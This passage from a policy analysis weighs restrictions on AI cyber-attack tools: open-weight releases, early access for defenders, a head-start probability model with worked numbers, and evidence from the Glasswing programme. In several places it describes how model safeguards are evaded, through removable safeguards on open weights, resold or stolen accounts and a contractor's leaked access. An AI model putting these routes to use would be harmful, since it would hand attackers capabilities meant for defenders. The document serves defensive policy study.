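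AISI lists many of these benefits and says that some of its own safety research requires access to weights. But the benefits are easiest to get for organisations like Hugging Face, which employs people who can set up and run a large model. The hospital probably can't run Kimi K3 and may not have anyone who can run a smaller model. It might gain more from a testing firm that runs an open model on its own machines, because the details of the hospital's weaknesses would then stay with the firm.

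### Open models in the attacks of autumn 2026

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency links the attacks' lower cost to freely available attack frameworks used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most common framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

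This is evidence that open models have made attacks cheaper, which matters a good deal in the attacker-cost inequality, but not that they have given attackers new abilities. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness exploited in these attacks and judged that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It thinks basic security measures would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

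The agency's mention of resellers also complicates the case against open weights, because resellers give criminals access to hosted models through accounts the provider has not knowingly sold them. If most of the attackers used resellers, better account checks would have done more than keeping weights closed, though no account check could have stopped attackers who used open models. A count of incidents by type of model would help more than another benchmark to show which route was more common, and the NCSC may be able to produce one from the cases it handles.

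### The dispute over publishing

Developers who release weights give mostly commercial reasons for doing so. Meta argued in 2024 that businesses wanted to adapt models, keep sensitive data in-house and avoid dependence on one supplier. It said that a company could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the price of GPT-4o, and admitted that wide adoption would also benefit Meta. These benefits improve security only when defenders use the models to find and fix flaws.

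Governments have encouraged publication too. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and a Chinese plan from the same month calls for cross-border open-source communities. Both governments therefore have economic and diplomatic reasons to favour openness, but they would have to weigh these against the risk of attacks on their own hospitals.

On the other side, AISI warns that publishing a highly cyber-capable model creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. It suggests combining several measures, including changes to training and outside audits, but does not propose a ban. Anthropic argues that a developer's duties should grow with a model's abilities, and that more capable models need stronger protection for their weights. A developer who followed that rule could hardly publish the weights of a model that needed such protection. Happe and colleagues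 give similar advice about models with offensive skills.

Uren (2026) argued in a June newsletter that advances in open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. AISI's tests the following month suggest that this was premature. On The Last Ones, the best open model it tested still performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, while Mythos Preview could finish the attack. But Uren's argument gets stronger with time, because restricting one model can't stop other developers from matching it and releasing their models openly.

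Others would judge each model by what it adds to existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in 2024, and America's standards agency, NIST, has since included it in draft guidance. Attackers gain very little if a developer publishes a model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and no cheaper to run.

The hard part of judging what open weights add is choosing what to compare them with. Public GPT-5.5 was about as skilled as Mythos Preview in AISI's April tests, but a hosted model with working safeguards is a poor substitute for weights that anyone can alter. A developer who compared only ability would conclude that publishing the weights gives attackers nothing new, when it might remove the main obstacle to misuse. The fairer comparison is with what attackers can actually use, including resold accounts. The comparison also has to be specific to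 the task because, as Commey notes, a model can replace another for finding flaws and still be unable to run an intrusion. The baseline also rises with every release, as it does for attack agents.

By this test, the case against publication is much stronger for the first open model that could solve Zero Energy than for another model at GLM-5.2's level. That first model would give attackers without a government's resources a capability they could otherwise get only by defeating a provider's controls, and nobody could withdraw it once it was published. A developer might still argue that defenders need the model more, but would have to show that enough defenders could run it and fix the vulnerabilities it found.

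Both kinds of developer also have reasons to misjudge the risk. Commey points out that a company selling access earns money from restricting it, whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company that publishes weights can attract users and undercut a competitor's product while other people are harmed by the attacks. Neither company's choice is good evidence of what would be best for everyone else.

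Testing before publication can correct for some of this. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested versions it had retrained for harmful uses. For open weights, this is more informative than testing the standard version, because attackers can remove the safeguards. OpenAI was testing its own product, however, so an outside check would also be worthwhile.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only on its own service from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Commey gives no security reason for the delay, so it may have had nothing to do with caution. Outside evaluators could have used those eleven days to test the model while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights. AISI instead planned to begin its comparison once the weights were public, when even an alarming result could not change the decision.

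## Whom each kind of restriction delays

People restrict attack tools to delay attackers until defenders have protected themselves. But a restriction rarely slows every attacker equally, and it can slow defenders too. To judge the earlier cases, we have to ask whom each restriction delayed and whether defenders were protected before the delay ended.

### The best delay for a single flaw

Economists first studied the simplest case, a flaw in one product. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. If the public body publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone can fix it. If it never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because its customers suffer most of the damage. The best deadline gives the vendor enough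 time to write a patch but not enough to put the work off.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions that must hold for a deadline like this to protect users. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three less likely to hold, which is roughly why Project Zero is shortening its deadline.

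Releasing a security update can also count as disclosure, since attackers can study the update to find the flaw it fixes. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor, a hacker and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort. When searching takes a lot of effort, the update reveals a flaw that the hacker might never have found, and users who don't install it are worse off. AI searches that take little effort therefore weaken one argument for secrecy, though they don't make publication right in every case.

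### When publication helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extended the question from flaws to research. Publication helps attackers only if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and can use it. It helps defenders only if the knowledge is new to them, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence to the people who need it.

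The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The form of the release determines who is in this zone. A new idea mostly helps experts who had nearly worked it out themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and a model's weights help people who could not afford to train the model. A ready-made exploit takes so little skill to use that even beginners benefit. An open-source agent let the unskilled French-speaking operator break into an insurer, though a research paper would have been no use to him.

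Disclosing software flaws does well by this test. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, that let anyone with one ordinary key work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. They expected AI research to resemble the locks more often than the software, largely because they had in mind faked voices and text, which exploit human habits that a patch can't fix.

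Attack agents fall between the two. Each flaw that an agent finds may have a simple patch, but defenders have to find thousands of these flaws, then write and install a patch for each.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer to the seventh team in the earlier example, though it works better as a rule for a conference or funder than for a single team.

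### Choosing defenders as well as restrictions

Differential access, a framework proposed in 2025, combines a decision about how much to restrict a model with a decision about whom to help. It has three approaches:

| Approach | Suitable capability | Who gets access | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low risk | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Metasploit |
| Manage access | Medium or higher risk | Different levels for different users, after checks | Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
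| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as skills that only governments now have | A few selected defenders | Project Glasswing at its launch |

The developer first rates the model's skills on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). It uses the highest rating, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then considers how many people depend on each defender and how mature the defender is, meaning how well it protects its own systems and how readily it can adopt new tools.

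Makers of operating systems come first because many people depend on them and they have the expertise to use a model well. Many power and water companies are just as critical but have less expertise, so they also get priority, along with help using what they are given. Security researchers usually come next because, although they can use a model well, fewer people depend on them directly.

Our hospital is in the same group as the power and water companies. It could benefit from one scheme under the framework, in which the operator of a very capable model keeps the model in-house and offers attack tests as a service. This resembles Anthropic's rule that a testing firm's clients receive a report and never prompt the model themselves.

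The framework uses capability as a stand-in for risk because the real risk is hard to estimate. This is practical but can mislead. Commey points out that two equally capable models may need different release policies if attackers can easily find a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can put one to use much faster.

### The race to get protected

Commey's model treats a head start as a race. Selected defenders get the model first. They finish deploying protection at a random time, at an average rate of μ per year, while skilled attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The developer releases the model to everyone at time τ. The head start is real only if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

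[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

The first bracket is the chance that the defenders would win without a public release. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time of the release.

If μ is 2.5, defenders need almost five months on average. If λ is 0.95, attackers need a little over a year. With half a year before release, the first bracket is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the second is 1 − e^(−1.725), or 0.822. Multiplying them gives a 59.6% chance of a real head start. If λ is 4 instead, attackers need only three months on average, the brackets become 0.385 and 0.961, and the chance falls to 37.0%.

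| Defenders' rate (μ) | Attackers' rate (λ) | Half a year | One year | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 59.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 37.0% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 54.9% | 55.5% | 55.6% |

When substitutes come fast, doubling the window from six months to a year adds less than 1.5 points, because there is a 96% chance that one side has finished by six months, and waiting longer can't change who won. Doubling the defenders' speed, as in the last row, adds about 18 points. Once a window is several months long, paying people to write, test and install patches therefore helps much more than extending it. Commey suggests tying public release to milestones, such as tested patches and the share of important software they cover, instead of a date.

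When the window is very short, lengthening it improves defenders' chances against both groups of attackers. Project Glasswing's launch partners had nine weeks before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. With μ at 2.5, the formula gives the partners a 33% chance against the slower attackers and 26% against the faster ones. These figures probably understate their chances, because many had used the model for several weeks before the launch and the public version had safeguards.

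### Are these rates realistic?

Commey chose 2.5 and 0.95 as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence on how fast defenders work. It tracks flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure coordinator, reported to vendors. Before they had Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms typically took about 109 days to fix such a flaw. That is close to the median of 101 days implied by a μ of 2.5, although Mosk's data leave out flaws that the firms never fixed.

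Open-source maintainers have been slower. At least 61% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known fix on 2 November. If all of them were real and Anthropic missed no patches, μ is at most about 1.1. With half a year before release, the chance of a head start would then be only 34% against the slower attackers and 20% against the faster ones. None of these estimates includes the time users take to install a patch, so the true rates of protection are lower.

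The attackers' rate is harder to estimate. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If attackers needed five and a half months on average, λ would be about 2.2. With μ at 2.5, half a year would then give defenders a 48% chance. But a particular gang's wait may be much longer than the gap between releases, or much shorter if it steals access to a closed model.

### Which release policy wins?

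The head-start formula is one part of a larger model in which Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access through a provider;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release;
- immediate release of open weights with default safeguards;
- immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions.

For each policy, the model adds up the benefits of access and subtracts the harm that attacks cause. It also subtracts a one-off penalty when a developer publishes weights that nobody can take back.

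In the main comparison, each policy is best under some assumptions. Controlled access is best when casual misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes. Early access for defenders is best when misuse is fairly high but many defenders would eventually benefit from having the model. Open weights with safeguards are best at moderate levels of misuse, and minimally restricted weights are best when misuse is so low that safeguards mostly hinder legitimate use.

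Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs varied within narrow bounds, but in 32.3% when the bounds were wide. Someone who wanted to defend or attack restriction could therefore change the result substantially by choosing different bounds, without changing the model. This makes the model more useful for identifying what needs to be measured than for choosing a policy.

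The head-start formula also leaves out several problems that occurred in the real cases, because it assumes that the patches work, that protection arrives all at once and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model. A Discord group was using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. But the formula also ignores any substitutes that excluded defenders find during the window, so it may understate how useful early access is.

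The assumption of a constant rate also matters. It means attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later week, but real substitutes often arrive suddenly when a rival releases a model. If attackers always got a substitute exactly three months after the defenders, rather than three months on average, the chance of a head start would be 46% instead of 37%, with μ at 2.5 and half a year before release. A single new open model could also reach attackers and excluded defenders on the same day, but their waits are independent in Commey's model.

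### A more favourable case for early access

Landolt and colleagues more clearly favour giving defenders an AI model first. In their analysis, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take another nine weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step per week, and a better AI model makes success more likely.

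Equal access may not help defenders, because a better model speeds up both sides and the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Based on the estimated success rates, if both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an exploit, while the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, preparing the exploit takes about twelve weeks, which puts the defender slightly ahead on average, though the attacker would still often finish first.

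They varied the models' estimated skills to allow for uncertainty, and early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on which model the developer was releasing. For Mythos Preview, the best early-access window was 24 weeks when the two sides were racing over two flaws, and 12 weeks when there was only one. They had to assume how much the developer loses by waiting, which also affects the best length.

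Their attackers can't get the new capability until the developer releases it, which amounts to setting λ at zero. With half a year and μ at 2.5, Commey's formula would then give defenders a 71% chance, almost double the 37% they have when λ is 4. In reality, GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview within weeks. The estimated success rates are also weak evidence, because they came from five simulated experts that all ran on GPT-5.1 and are likely to share its mistakes. The argument about the extra steps is sound, but the 168 days shouldn't guide a real release.

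### Skilled attackers and casual ones

Restrictions affect skilled and casual attackers very differently. Skilled attackers, the only group discussed so far, look for a substitute when they can't get a tool, while casual attackers usually use whatever is easy to get.

Commey measures what a release adds for each group by comparing it with what that group would have had otherwise. With his illustrative rates of finding substitutes, skilled attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking one after a year of restriction, while ordinary defenders, whose rate is 0.70, have a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability than to the skilled attackers'. Casual attackers might have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release would give them nearly the full benefit.

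On these assumptions, restriction works mainly against casual attackers, but it also hinders ordinary defenders. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than skilled attackers do. With a substitution rate of 0.2 for skilled attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release helps the attackers about 3.7 times as much as it helps the defenders.

The distinction also matters for removable safeguards on open weights, because these safeguards mainly deter casual users. Commey supports keeping them provided that they prevent more harm from casual misuse than they cause by slowing defenders, after accounting for the other benefits and drawbacks of each kind of release.

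How long the delay lasts depends on what leaks. Vetting only raised Conti's costs, but once someone skilled had cracked Cobalt Strike, casual attackers could use the copy without deceiving the seller. A stolen account for a hosted model is harder to spread because the provider can close it. Casual attackers therefore gain most from leaks that a skilled person can turn into something easy to share.

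Friction stops casual attackers only if they have no easy alternative, such as a free general-purpose agent. Nobody has measured how much harm comes from people who could not attack without an easy public release. Commey lists this among the quantities that a serious release decision would require.

### Did protection reach defenders first under Glasswing?

Mosk provides the best evidence on this question. He compared thirteen Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. He counted the flaws in their products that became public in the six months before the launch and the six months after.

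The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 flaws per firm per month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even more. The number of published flaws that the Glasswing firms' own teams had found rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. The median time between reserving a flaw's public identification number and publishing its details fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were evidently not just publishing an old backlog.

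The extra work did not noticeably slow repairs. The firms fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative as quickly as before, and Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass on fixes. But Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws that had become public. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Many of the remaining flaws may have been waiting for repair.

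Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because a smaller share of flaws were already under attack when they became public. This is encouraging but easy to overstate, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If firms disclose 2.2 times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by more than half even if no attacks were prevented.

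The study shows that the extra disclosures did not bring a matching rise in attacks, as some might reasonably have feared. It is weaker evidence that Glasswing prevented attacks, because attackers exploit so few flaws (roughly five a month across all thirteen firms before the launch) that a modest fall would be hard to detect.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%. That comparison ends in May, before Anthropic admitted more partners, so it may miss later gains. Chinese firms also differ from American ones in size and disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that China changed its rules around the launch.

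After the launch, outside researchers who had previously searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They had moved to software that the model hadn't searched. This shift may have unexpectedly helped some of the smaller suppliers that Glasswing left out, if those suppliers could fix what the researchers found.

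Mosk's study shows that flaws reached the firms' repair teams sooner and that many fixes followed. But Mosk could not see when users installed the patches, so the study does not show whether the hospital was protected before an attacker arrived.

### The cases compared

Restrictions can also affect defenders differently depending on their country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, considers a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders lack the same capability because of price, a lack of infrastructure or another state's export decision. The June order briefly cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's two best models in this way, and American users lost access as well.

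In the table, "leaks" include legal substitutes as well as stolen or copied tools, since either can end a delay.

| What was released | Who was delayed | How the restriction was enforced | How it leaked | What evidence exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit and Mimikatz, free to everyone | Almost nobody | No restriction | No leak needed | Many groups used them, but nobody knows how many attacks would have failed without them |
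| Cobalt Strike, sold to vetted buyers | Casual attackers until cracked copies spread; some defenders whom the seller refused; skilled gangs hardly at all | Customer checks and licences, then court orders and takedowns | Cracked copies and a front company | Its share of investigated break-ins fell sharply, but attackers had other tools |
| HexStrike AI and similar agents, published as open source | Almost nobody who had access to a capable model | None on the agent; model providers could close accounts | No leak needed | One suspected state-linked group used HexStrike AI; an unskilled operator stole data with the general-purpose agent Hermes |
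| A study of a GPT-4 attack agent, without its prompt | Probably less skilled attackers, for a while; researchers who wanted to check the results | The researchers shared the prompt only on request | Other teams published complete agents | No measurement of the delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, given to selected defenders | Casual attackers; skilled ones for a few weeks or more; defenders outside the programme | Anthropic hosted the model and chose the users | A contractor's access let in a chat group; GPT-5.5 soon had similar skills | Mosk found more disclosures and no slower repairs, but most reported open-source flaws remained unpatched |
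| Models with looser safeguards, for vetted users | Casual attackers; independent researchers and some small firms | Identity checks, access tiers and monitoring | Stolen accounts and front companies are the main risks | No published totals for wrongful refusals or misuse by approved users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn under the June order | All their users, including defenders; attackers with other models hardly at all | A licence requirement, which led Anthropic to switch both off | Other public models remained available | No known attack prevented |
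| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, published as open weights | People without the hardware or skill to run them, unless they rented access | Safeguards that users can remove | Anyone can copy the weights | Open models have made attacks cheaper, and Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in |
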